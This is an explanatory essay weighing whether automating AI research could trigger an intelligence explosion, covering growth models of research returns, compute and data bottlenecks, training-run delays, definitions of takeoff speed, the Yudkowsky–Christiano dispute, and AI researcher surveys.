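Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation. *A* stands for the quality of AI software and *E* for the amount of research labour:

*rate of change of A = A^(1 − β) × E^λ*

The number λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many. The number β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

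*percentage growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β*

While people do the research, *E* depends on how many of them a company hires. After full automation, *E* rises in proportion to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into the equation gives

*percentage growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)*

The returns to research effort, *r*, equal λ divided by β. As the software improves, its percentage rate of progress rises if *r* is above 1, stays steady if *r* is exactly 1, and falls if *r* is below 1.

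Chan and colleagues work through a case in which λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each time the software doubles in quality, the extra labour multiplies the pace of progress by about 2.64 (2 to the power 1.40), while the greater difficulty divides it by about 2.01. The pace therefore rises by 31%, and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how fast better software reduces the compute needed for training.

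The table compares this with two other cases, in which β is the same but extra researchers help less.

| | λ = 1.40, *r* = 1.39 | λ = 1.01, *r* = 1 | λ = 0.80, *r* = 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 4.5 months | 5.2 months |
| Third doubling | 2.6 months | 4.5 months | 6.0 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 8.1 months |
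| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 14.4 months |
| All nine | 17 months | 41 months | 78 months |

When λ is 1.40, progress is more than ten times as fast after nine doublings, which take about 17 months. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks. If the pattern continued, all the remaining doublings would fit into less than two more months, and *A* would become infinite in month 19. *A* can't become infinite, so the equation has to stop working before then.

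When λ is 0.80, the extra labour multiplies the pace by only 1.74 at each doubling. This is too little to offset the greater difficulty, so each doubling takes about 16% longer than the last. Progress that slows like this can still add up to a large change if it starts fast enough. In this case, the software becomes 512 times as good in six and a half years.

The value of 1.40 for λ is surprisingly high, since it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ord describes a version of the same model in which λ can't exceed 1, because people who work on a problem at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and have to coordinate. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, *r* would be 0.99, and progress would slow very gradually.

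It isn't quite fair to change λ alone, though. If the number of researchers and the quality of software both grow at steady rates, the data mainly show *r*, the number of times quality doubles for each doubling of researchers. A smaller λ would then go with a smaller β. With λ at 1 and *r* still at 1.39, progress would become ten times as fast after about 23 months instead of 17. The high λ therefore affects the timetable less than any error in *r* would.

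The equation also gives absurd results if we apply it far outside the data. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single frontier lab's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while these companies employ thousands of people. Their calculation starts from today's pace and omits this jump in labour. With λ at 1.40, a thousandfold increase in labour would shorten the first doubling from 4.5 months to about 12 minutes. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models may not hold for enormous amounts of labour, since economists have mostly tested them on growth of a few per cent a year.

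### What the data show about r

The values of λ and β are averages from Ho and Whitfill's 2025 analysis of three areas of AI research. They measured research labour by the number of people who had published papers in each area. Their central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, so all three point to acceleration.

But the estimates are very uncertain. Their 90% intervals, which have a 90% chance of containing the true value under the assumptions of the analysis, run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71, and from 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last excludes values below 1, at which the loop would fade.

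The estimates may also be too high, because they come from a period when compute was growing rapidly. Suppose software quality doubled 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled, but a third of that progress was possible only because researchers had more compute. Without the extra compute, quality would have doubled about 0.93 times, and *r* would be below 1. Chan and colleagues point out that the transformer brings much larger gains in large training runs than in small ones. Researchers might find fewer such gains if the stock of chips stayed constant, as it does in a software-driven intelligence explosion.

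Other omissions could make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better ways of using tools. Counting researchers also doesn't account for the possibility that one brilliant researcher can do what a great many mediocre ones can't. If AI gets smarter as well as cheaper to run, effective labour could grow faster than the equation assumes.

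Another problem is that the estimates measure how much compute it takes to train a model, while the loop depends on how many AI researchers a lab can run, and therefore on how much compute it takes to use a trained model. Nobody knows whether research effort brings similar returns in training and in use.

The data therefore weakly support an *r* above 1. The lowest central estimate, 1.2, would fall to 1 if only a sixth of the measured progress depended on extra compute. An earlier analysis, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also concluded that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson wrote that analysis and also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, so the two aren't independent.

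### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that AI's intelligence will grow explosively. Two of them, bottlenecks and physical limits, concern the resources that repeated self-improvement requires. The other three are that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, that good ideas become harder to find, and that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing capacity behind it.

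Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish in shallow water are caught first and the rest are deeper and harder to catch. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Spending on agricultural research in rich countries rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

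His main example is computer chips. According to a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept up Moore's law only by spending far more on research.

Thorstad is right that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't remove this problem, because the easy discoveries would be gone whoever was looking. But the model already includes the problem as β, and the question is whether research ability grows fast enough to overcome it.

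Chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, but their returns to research were still far above the threshold for acceleration. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort increased eighteenfold over the same period, which is about four doublings. Capacity therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, which implies an *r* of about 5.

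This example shows that research can become much less productive without *r* falling below 1. It doesn't mean that *r* is 5 for AI software, because Bloom and colleagues measured research effort in dollars, which paid for equipment as well as people. As Chan and colleagues note, *r* is lower when only labour increases.

A commenter on Harris's Effective Altruism Forum summary of Thorstad's paper made a similar point about the whole economy. Standard growth models can have strong diminishing returns and still predict ever faster growth, provided that AI can do most useful work and economic output can pay for more AI workers. Someone replied in the paper's defense that Thorstad never treats diminishing returns as decisive, but lists them as one reason for doubt and asks advocates for arguments strong enough to overcome it.

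Those arguments must be stronger for some claims than for others. The singularity hypothesis, as Thorstad defines it, requires acceleration to last until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. For progress to become ten times as fast in the worked case, *r* has to stay near 1.4 only until software is about 400 times as good. Someone could share Thorstad's doubts about the hypothesis and still expect a year or two of sharp acceleration.

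Thorstad also finds the existing arguments weak. To support the idea that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in design ability, Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person. He thought a relatively small difference in ability explained why Turing could design a computer and the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad replies that Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but worse at designing machines. These are good objections, and one episode from the 1930s and 1940s is weak evidence about returns after many rounds of self-improvement.

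Thorstad's reply to Bostrom is less convincing. Bostrom argued that each unit of improvement gets easier as machines get more capable, and cited the regular doubling of computer capacity under what he took to be constant effort. Thorstad correctly points out that the effort rose eighteenfold. But the last of the 21 doublings added about a million times as much capacity as the first, so the effort per unit of capacity still fell sharply, as Bostrom's argument requires.

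Thorstad's conclusion that improvement is getting harder in Bostrom's sense also depends on the claim that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. He cites a 2022 study by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

Whether a gain counts as linear can depend on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard chess rating. But Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in points is an exponential rise in those odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence.

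The model avoids much of this difficulty by counting how many AI researchers a lab can run. Thorstad's objection is therefore stronger against Good's version, in which machines become more intelligent, than against one in which they become cheaper and more numerous.

### The time that each cycle takes

AI improves in steps, but the equation treats progress as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately contributed to the next one. Ord shows that accounting for the steps changes the most extreme prediction of such models, that *A* becomes infinite by a particular date.

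Reaching infinity by a particular date would take infinitely many rounds of improvement before then. This is possible in theory if the rounds get shorter fast enough. In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff imagined AIs taking over the work of doubling computer speed, with each doubling making the AIs work twice as fast. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would take four years in total.

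If the trips instead took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, they would also become arbitrarily short. But the first hundred would take about 5 years and the first million about 14. The total would keep growing without limit, so only a finite number of trips could happen before any given date.

Growth also never reaches infinity if each round of improvement takes some minimum time, however large the improvements are. Suppose a system starts at level 1 and each month adds the square of its current level. It rises to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes ten trillion in the sixth month, but it stays finite.

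As this example suggests, Ord's result rules out very little that people worry about, because growth can be faster than exponential without a vertical asymptote.

The result does affect the worked case, in which the ninth doubling takes about 16 days. Labs can use some improvements straight away, such as a cheaper way of running an existing model. Others have to wait for a new training run, and the equation leaves out this delay.

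Ord also warns against drawing firm conclusions from a short period of measured growth. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and its growth rate kept rising in this way, it would never reach infinity, though it might seem to be heading there. Returns could also be high now and low later, or the reverse. An *r* above 1 over recent years is some evidence for an explosion, but it doesn't establish what happens after many more doublings. This supports Thorstad's objection to arguing from one moment in the history of computing, although Ord takes explosive growth much more seriously than Thorstad does.

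### Whether today's loop is too weak

The futurist and science-fiction author Ramez Naam estimated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Naam expects very rapid progress and AI that at some point improves itself autonomously, but doubts that this would lead to a runaway process without a major conceptual breakthrough.

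Chan and colleagues are more optimistic about the strength of the loop. They agree that automation hasn't yet raised productivity enough to set off an explosion, but they think newer systems are probably getting close. So the two sides disagree about how much has to change before the loop sustains itself.

In a second post, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam called the estimate tentative and summarised some of the evidence. OpenAI's use of AI per researcher, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), had grown 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher had grown only 1.6-fold. If the number of experiments grows as a fixed power of token use, these figures imply a power of about 0.1, so doubling the number of experiments would take about a thousand times as many tokens.

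If λ were really 0.1, an intelligence explosion would be impossible with β near its measured value. But tokens and experiments are poor measures of the quantities in the model. A researcher may use tokens to write better code or analyse results more carefully without running more experiments, and the number of experiments also depends on how much compute is available for them. Most importantly, people still direct the research, which limits how much extra AI labour can add.

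Naam also cites OpenAI's internal records, in which its models completed only 86% of research tasks shorter than 15 minutes without human help. This is a good reason to doubt that AI is about to take over research, but it doesn't show how much each improvement would speed up the next once AI had taken over.

The objection to the assumed value of λ is more important. Naam notes that in Chan and colleagues' calculation, doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. In the experiments Naam reviews, adding AI agents to a hard problem brings much smaller gains, which often shrink with each doubling and may stop. If each doubling of agents adds only a fixed amount of progress, while each doubling of software quality requires a fixed percentage more research, the loop can't sustain itself.

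These experiments are more relevant than the token figures, but they measure how well many copies of a model solve a single difficult problem. An AI lab has many problems to work on, and Naam accepts that more agents can solve many problems faster. Later generations of AI researchers would also be better models, not just more copies of the same one. About 10,000 OpenAI agents, working at once for 88 hours, did solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. That shows a large team can solve a very hard problem, but it doesn't show how much less a team of 1,000 would have achieved.

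METR's finding that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace of progress doesn't settle the question either. *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee, reports that some sceptics attribute the progress to spending on compute, which is growing even faster. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. But even if AI caused most of it, the pace could rise while AI takes over more of the work and then stop rising. If the pace kept rising after AI had taken over the work, while the lab's stock of chips stayed roughly the same, that would be evidence for an *r* above 1.

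### How many researchers accept the argument

AI Impacts argued that an explosive feedback loop could speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years, and asked researchers how likely this argument was to be "broadly correct". The 2016 answers were spread almost evenly from unlikely to likely.

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents in 2016 |
|---|---|
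| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

Half the respondents thought the argument was more likely wrong than right, and 29% thought it was more likely right. No single answer got much more than a quarter of the responses. When AI Impacts repeated the question in 2022, the median answer was "about even". With opinion this divided, that median doesn't mean that most researchers were undecided.

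The question also combines the feedback claim with others. A researcher who thinks *r* is 1.4 could still answer "unlikely", because factories and clinical trials might keep technology as a whole from speeding up tenfold in five years. But the argument is easier to accept because it concludes only that the loop "could" have this effect.

People who follow AI closely also disagree about the narrower claim. In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) accepted that AI is improving itself and expected a year or more of rapid progress, but not a fast takeoff. Chan and colleagues thought diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion, though they stressed that the data were limited and the model simple. To estimate *r* better, they wanted companies to report how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments, and compute for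 running AI researchers.

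## The claim that computing power, data and time will not stop the process

Even if research ability grows faster than ideas get harder to find, AI researchers still need chips for their experiments and data for their models. They also have to wait for training runs to finish and for people to do whatever AI can't. A severe shortage of any of these could stop an intelligence explosion, however capable the AI was.

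In the 2025 interviews by Field and colleagues, compute came up as a possible limit in 11 of the 25 conversations and data in 5. Technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16. These counts don't show how many participants thought a shortage would stop the process. Some who mentioned compute saw it as an engineering problem, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. A participant who didn't mention data may not have thought of it in a conversation of 40 to 60 minutes.

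### Compute for experiments

In a software-driven intelligence explosion, the stock of chips stays roughly constant, and the AI systems doing the research must share it with the experiments they run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding AI grew 100-fold in six months.

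A lab with many more researchers but no more chips might still make much faster progress if the researchers used the extra time to choose and design their experiments better. In that case, labour would be a substitute for compute. But if the only way to find out whether an idea works is to run a large experiment, most of the extra researchers would have to wait for chips, which would make labour and compute complements.

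Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is high when one input can easily replace the other. If compute and labour have equal weight and both start at 1, a standard formula is

*research effort = (½ × compute^p + ½ × labour^p)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1) / σ*

If σ is 0.5, *p* is −1. With compute fixed and 1,000 times as much labour, research effort is 1 / (0.5 + 0.0005), or just under 2. No amount of labour can raise it above 2. If σ is 2, *p* is 0.5, and the same increase in labour raises research effort about 266-fold. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of compute times labour.

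| Increase in labour, with compute fixed | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.00 | 32 | 266 |

Research effort has a ceiling whenever σ is below 1, but the ceiling can be high. If σ is 0.8, for example, the ceiling is 16 times the starting level, which could allow a lot of acceleration first. The research group Epoch AI made this point in a passage quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Epoch knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, but noted that inputs often complement each other in other parts of the economy.

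### Two estimates from the same four labs

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If compute can easily replace labour, labs should have responded by buying much more compute per researcher.

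The first version of the analysis estimates the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and compute at 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. The second version gives −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The versions give different results because the second counts experiments close to the size of the lab's best model, not units of compute. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training runs grow 1,000-fold, an experiment of that size costs 100 times as much as before. In the data, such experiments became more expensive relative to researchers. If the two were substitutes, the share of labs' spending that went to wages should have risen, but it fell.

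If σ is below 1, an explosion is possible in the model only if discoveries make later ones so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could have set one off by themselves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. So their first estimate leaves an explosion possible, provided that gains in research ability also outweigh diminishing returns, but their second nearly rules one out.

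The data aren't good enough to decide between them. Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every lab in every year. This fixes the number of full-sized experiments by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. The categories may not match exactly, but the large difference shows how little outsiders know about the ratio.

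The first estimate also fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold. It would still allow considerable acceleration, since with equal weights, 1,000 times as much labour would raise research effort more than 15-fold. In an online discussion of the paper, Whitfill said that σ might fall over time, so an explosion could begin and then gradually stop.

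A σ of exactly 1 could also prevent an explosion. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, considered this case with two thirds of the weight on compute, so that 1,000 times as much labour raises research effort only tenfold. This cut the returns to research effort by about two thirds, to below 1. The more optimistic estimates of those returns therefore depend on compute having less weight than in this case.

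### Smaller experiments and more chips

Labs could get around a shortage of compute by learning more from small experiments. If an experiment a thousandth of full size gives the same information, a lab can run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed gain like this doesn't change whether an explosion is possible. To keep up with a growing AI workforce, researchers would need to learn from ever smaller experiments.

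The evidence is mixed on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and that more research could improve these predictions. But Gundlach and colleagues, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, estimated that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for the main stage of training 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. If much of the progress appears only at large scale, small experiments will not show it.

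Another way around the shortage is to make more and better chips. The explosion would then no longer be driven purely by software, but AI could help design chips, and the money it earns could pay for factories. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simulation based on recent trends, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere led to a mathematical singularity within six years.

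The simulation shows that weak loops can reinforce each other, so a software loop that would fade by itself doesn't rule out an explosion. But the simulation doesn't show that the economy could follow this path, since new factories and power stations take years to build. Local opposition can also stop construction. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

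Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds are judgements, not measurements. Chip production has the highest odds, but it is also likely to be slow because it depends on building physical things.

### How to settle the compute question

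The most direct test would be for labs to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Because this is expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI in place of human researchers. Their cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

We would probably learn little from that survey. In the table, doubling labour raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2, and managers probably couldn't judge such a small difference. With 100 times as much labour, research effort rises about twofold if σ is 0.5 and 30-fold if it is 2. A lab can create an increase in labour that large for an experiment by running 100 times as many AI agents, though it couldn't hire that many people.

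The trials would also have to cover models of several sizes to show whether larger models require larger experiments, which is the main difference between Whitfill and Wu's two versions. Spending figures from the labs would help in the meantime, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers.

### Data

Language models learned most of what they know from text that people wrote, and the amount of such text is limited. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to show a superhuman system how to do better.

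AI can produce some of its own data. In mathematics and programming, a model can attempt a problem many times and learn from the attempts that succeed, because a computer can check them. This method also suits some AI research, since an agent can change training code and soon measure whether it runs faster. The method is harder to use in biology, where testing an idea may take months of laboratory work.

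A shortage of data might therefore limit what AI becomes good at without stopping the loop. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The loop depends only on the narrow abilities, so AI could keep getting better at optimising its own code while making slow progress at running a hospital.

But the loop could also stall if algorithms and data are hard to separate. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most progress in algorithms has been progress in data. Some of it came from filtering out poor text, which seems to be a one-time gain. Designing new training tasks looks more promising because AI could do much of the work, but developers are only beginning to learn how to do it well. Ho and colleagues argued in 2024 that most new algorithms make better use of existing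 data. If so, data is less likely to become a bottleneck.

### Tasks that resist automation

The work that people still do limits how fast research can go, but people's share of the research can shrink. If that share halved every year, the maximum speed-up would double every year. Davidson and colleagues find that these bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if automation advances fast enough.

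This only moves the disagreement to how fast automation will advance. Chan and colleagues call the evidence indirect and say nobody has data on which tasks will remain difficult to automate or how much those tasks would hold up the rest. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) likewise treats the strength of bottlenecks as one of three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field, along with the share of tasks AI does and how productive it is at them.

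AI may also be much better at improving some parts of a model than others. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that stage's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before, so efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part that hasn't improved holds it back. A spurt could look like the start of an intelligence explosion, especially if the part that AI improves is the easiest to measure.

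### Steps that take a fixed time

According to Chan and colleagues, training a leading model can take three months or more. If every improvement required a new training run of that length, a lab could complete at most four rounds a year, however many AI researchers it had.

Developers can improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch, either by training it further or by giving it better tools. More efficient training also lets a lab reach a given level of ability sooner, though labs may prefer to train a more capable model in the same time. Forethought found it plausible in 2025 that such workarounds would allow an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues agree that the workarounds exist but say it is unclear how far they can go. They also say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would limit progress.

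Waiting is also a problem within a single round of research. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of raising a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. The standard models instead assume that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast.

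Trammell's own model limits useful research effort to the number of researchers that a lab's tools can coordinate. A lab with a million AI researchers and tools for coordinating 10,000 would progress no faster than one with 10,000. If the tools improve as fast as the workforce grows, the usual predictions of an explosion still hold. If the tools improve somewhat more slowly, an explosion can still occur but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

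AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and results. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Trammell still thinks automation will probably lead to a technological explosion, and presents the constraint as a reason to doubt forecasts of when it will happen. Researchers could test the constraint by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, for the same length of time and seeing when additional agents stop helping. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that limit rises.

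### Whether the loop can sustain itself today

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more people or chips, which they call "self-sustaining acceleration". They frame the question this way to avoid measuring each bottleneck separately, since any bottleneck in research would show up as a smaller gain in research productivity when the models improve.

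The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score of a model's ability. When software becomes three times as efficient, models gain about seven points. To keep progress from slowing, those seven points have to roughly triple the amount of research done, an increase of about 15% per point. If the increase per point is larger, progress accelerates.

The actual gain seems to have been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive over those 16 points, as staff reported, the gain was about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain was probably even smaller. But they also think the gain has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

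The 15% threshold is much less certain than it looks, because it assumes that software efficiency and research inputs both triple every year. The paper also lists an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year. With everything else unchanged, that figure would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the 9% would then be enough. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that at least one input is growing very fast.

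In October, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them 12 times as productive, which could also change the result. A rise from four times to 12 times would meet the 15% threshold if the newer model scored no more than about seven points above the older one. But METR considered the staff's answers very weak evidence.

These economists' papers share authors, so they are not fully independent of one another. Trammell, Whitfill and Wu all co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. Basil Halperin co-wrote that paper and the one by Davidson and colleagues. Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek, who wrote the second paper with Halperin, also signed the joint paper by Chan and colleagues.

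## The claim that the change will be fast

Even if an intelligence explosion got past every bottleneck, it could take ten weeks or ten years. Writers on AI call how fast it happens "takeoff speed", but they use the phrase for at least four different things, so the same person can expect a fast takeoff in one sense and a slow one in another.

### Four meanings of takeoff speed

This claim is about how many months or years AI takes to get from roughly human level to far beyond it. The answer depends heavily on which milestones are used. Suppose AI takes over AI research in 2028, matches people at every job in 2030 and far surpasses them in 2031. The takeoff lasts three years if measured from the first milestone, but one year if measured from the second. Two forecasters who expect the same events on the same dates can therefore report different speeds.

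Takeoff speed can also mean the rate of progress compared with the past. If AI improves ten times as fast as before, it makes ten years' worth of advances in one year. But if that rate lasts only a month, AI advances only as much as it used to in ten months, which may not be very far. The calculation by Chan and colleagues in which progress becomes ten times as fast within 17 months is about this rate.

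Some people use "fast" to mean a sudden jump. If models gain ten points a year on some test and a new one scores 50 points above its predecessor, that is five years of progress in one step. Progress could then go back to ten points a year. Progress can also be very rapid without jumps, if a lab finishes a slightly better model every week.

Others mean that one project leaves the rest of the world behind, instead of the whole economy speeding up together. Whether that happens depends partly on how quickly AI improves. If AI's abilities double every year, a three-month lead makes a lab's AI about 19% more capable than its nearest rival's. If they double every month, the same lead makes it eight times as capable. Rivals can still catch up by copying or stealing the leader's methods.

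### Yudkowsky and Christiano

Many arguments about takeoff speed go back to a dispute between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the standard method of training language models on human feedback. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Christiano proposed a test based on world economic output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without a four-year doubling before it.

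World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling it in four years would take growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought someone would build an AI that is mediocre at research before anyone built one that is superb at it. Companies would use the mediocre AI to make money and to improve AI, so the economy would already be growing quickly when the superb one arrived. On this view, a slow takeoff means that AI has large effects sooner, because its weaker versions have large effects too.

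Yudkowsky expected AI to cross a threshold, which he compared in a 2008 book chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", to the one crossed by the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Physicists added layer after layer of uranium and graphite without starting a self-sustaining reaction, until each neutron produced slightly more than one new neutron on average. When that average was 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky also argued from evolution. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a similar design, but only people have built a civilisation.

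Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a fairly small change in what it selected for could bring an enormous gain. AI companies have been trying to build useful abilities all along, so they should have left fewer easy gains to find at once. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will make a sudden jump like the one from chimpanzees to humans, but the argument is weaker for abilities that companies don't yet know how to train.

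In a written exchange in 2021, Yudkowsky also objected to measuring takeoff by economic output. He argued that regulation and slow-moving industries could keep AI from raising output much, so a lab might build a superintelligence while economic statistics still looked normal.

A takeoff that is "slow" in Christiano's sense can still be very fast in calendar time. If output doubles in four years, then in two, then in one, the economy is eight times as large after seven years. If each doubling continues to take half as long as the one before, the next five take less than a year in total. AI could also go from human level to far beyond it in six months during those seven years, and the takeoff would still be slow by this test. So two people who disagree about whether takeoff will be "slow" may both expect the world to be unrecognisable within a decade.

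In the same 2021 exchange, Christiano and Yudkowsky tested their views by estimating the chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said about 8%, and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. These results favour Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's by at least two to one, but both men had thought the outcome unlikely, and surprising progress in mathematics is only weak evidence about what happens after AI takes over AI research.

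Events since then have supported both Christiano and Yudkowsky, on different points. As Christiano expected, labs started using mediocre AI researchers before they had superb ones, and the work passed to AI in stages. Yudkowsky was right that AI's abilities could run far ahead of its effect on the economy. AI has solved famous mathematical problems and writes most of the code at leading labs, but world output has not come close to doubling in four years.

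### What AI researchers expect after human-level AI

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers directly about the rate of progress. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), respondents had to assume that HLMI, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, will exist at some point. They then estimated the chance that global technological improvement would "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" as a result, within two years and within thirty years of that point.

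The median answers were 20% for two years and 80% for thirty. Grace and colleagues found the same medians in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Over those seven years, the combined forecast for HLMI moved from 2061 to 2047, but the typical view of how fast things would move afterwards didn't change.

Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but thought it a substantial possibility, which is a fair reading of the 20%. The 80% is harder to interpret, because the question asks about two points 28 years apart. Someone who expects progress to become ten times as fast three years after HLMI can give the same two answers as someone who expects it after 25 years.

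Starting the two years at HLMI is also a problem, because HLMI includes physical tasks and AI could take over AI research long before it arrives. A respondent who thinks progress will already have sped up by then might see little reason to expect a further tenfold increase in the next two years. "Global technological improvement" covers far more than AI, and AI could improve ten times as fast without other technologies doing the same.

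In the 2023 survey, 60% of researchers said their own area of AI had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it, and 17% said the first half. This suggests that progress had accelerated before AI did much of the research, although the field also had far more people and computing power in the later years.

### Forecasts from late 2026

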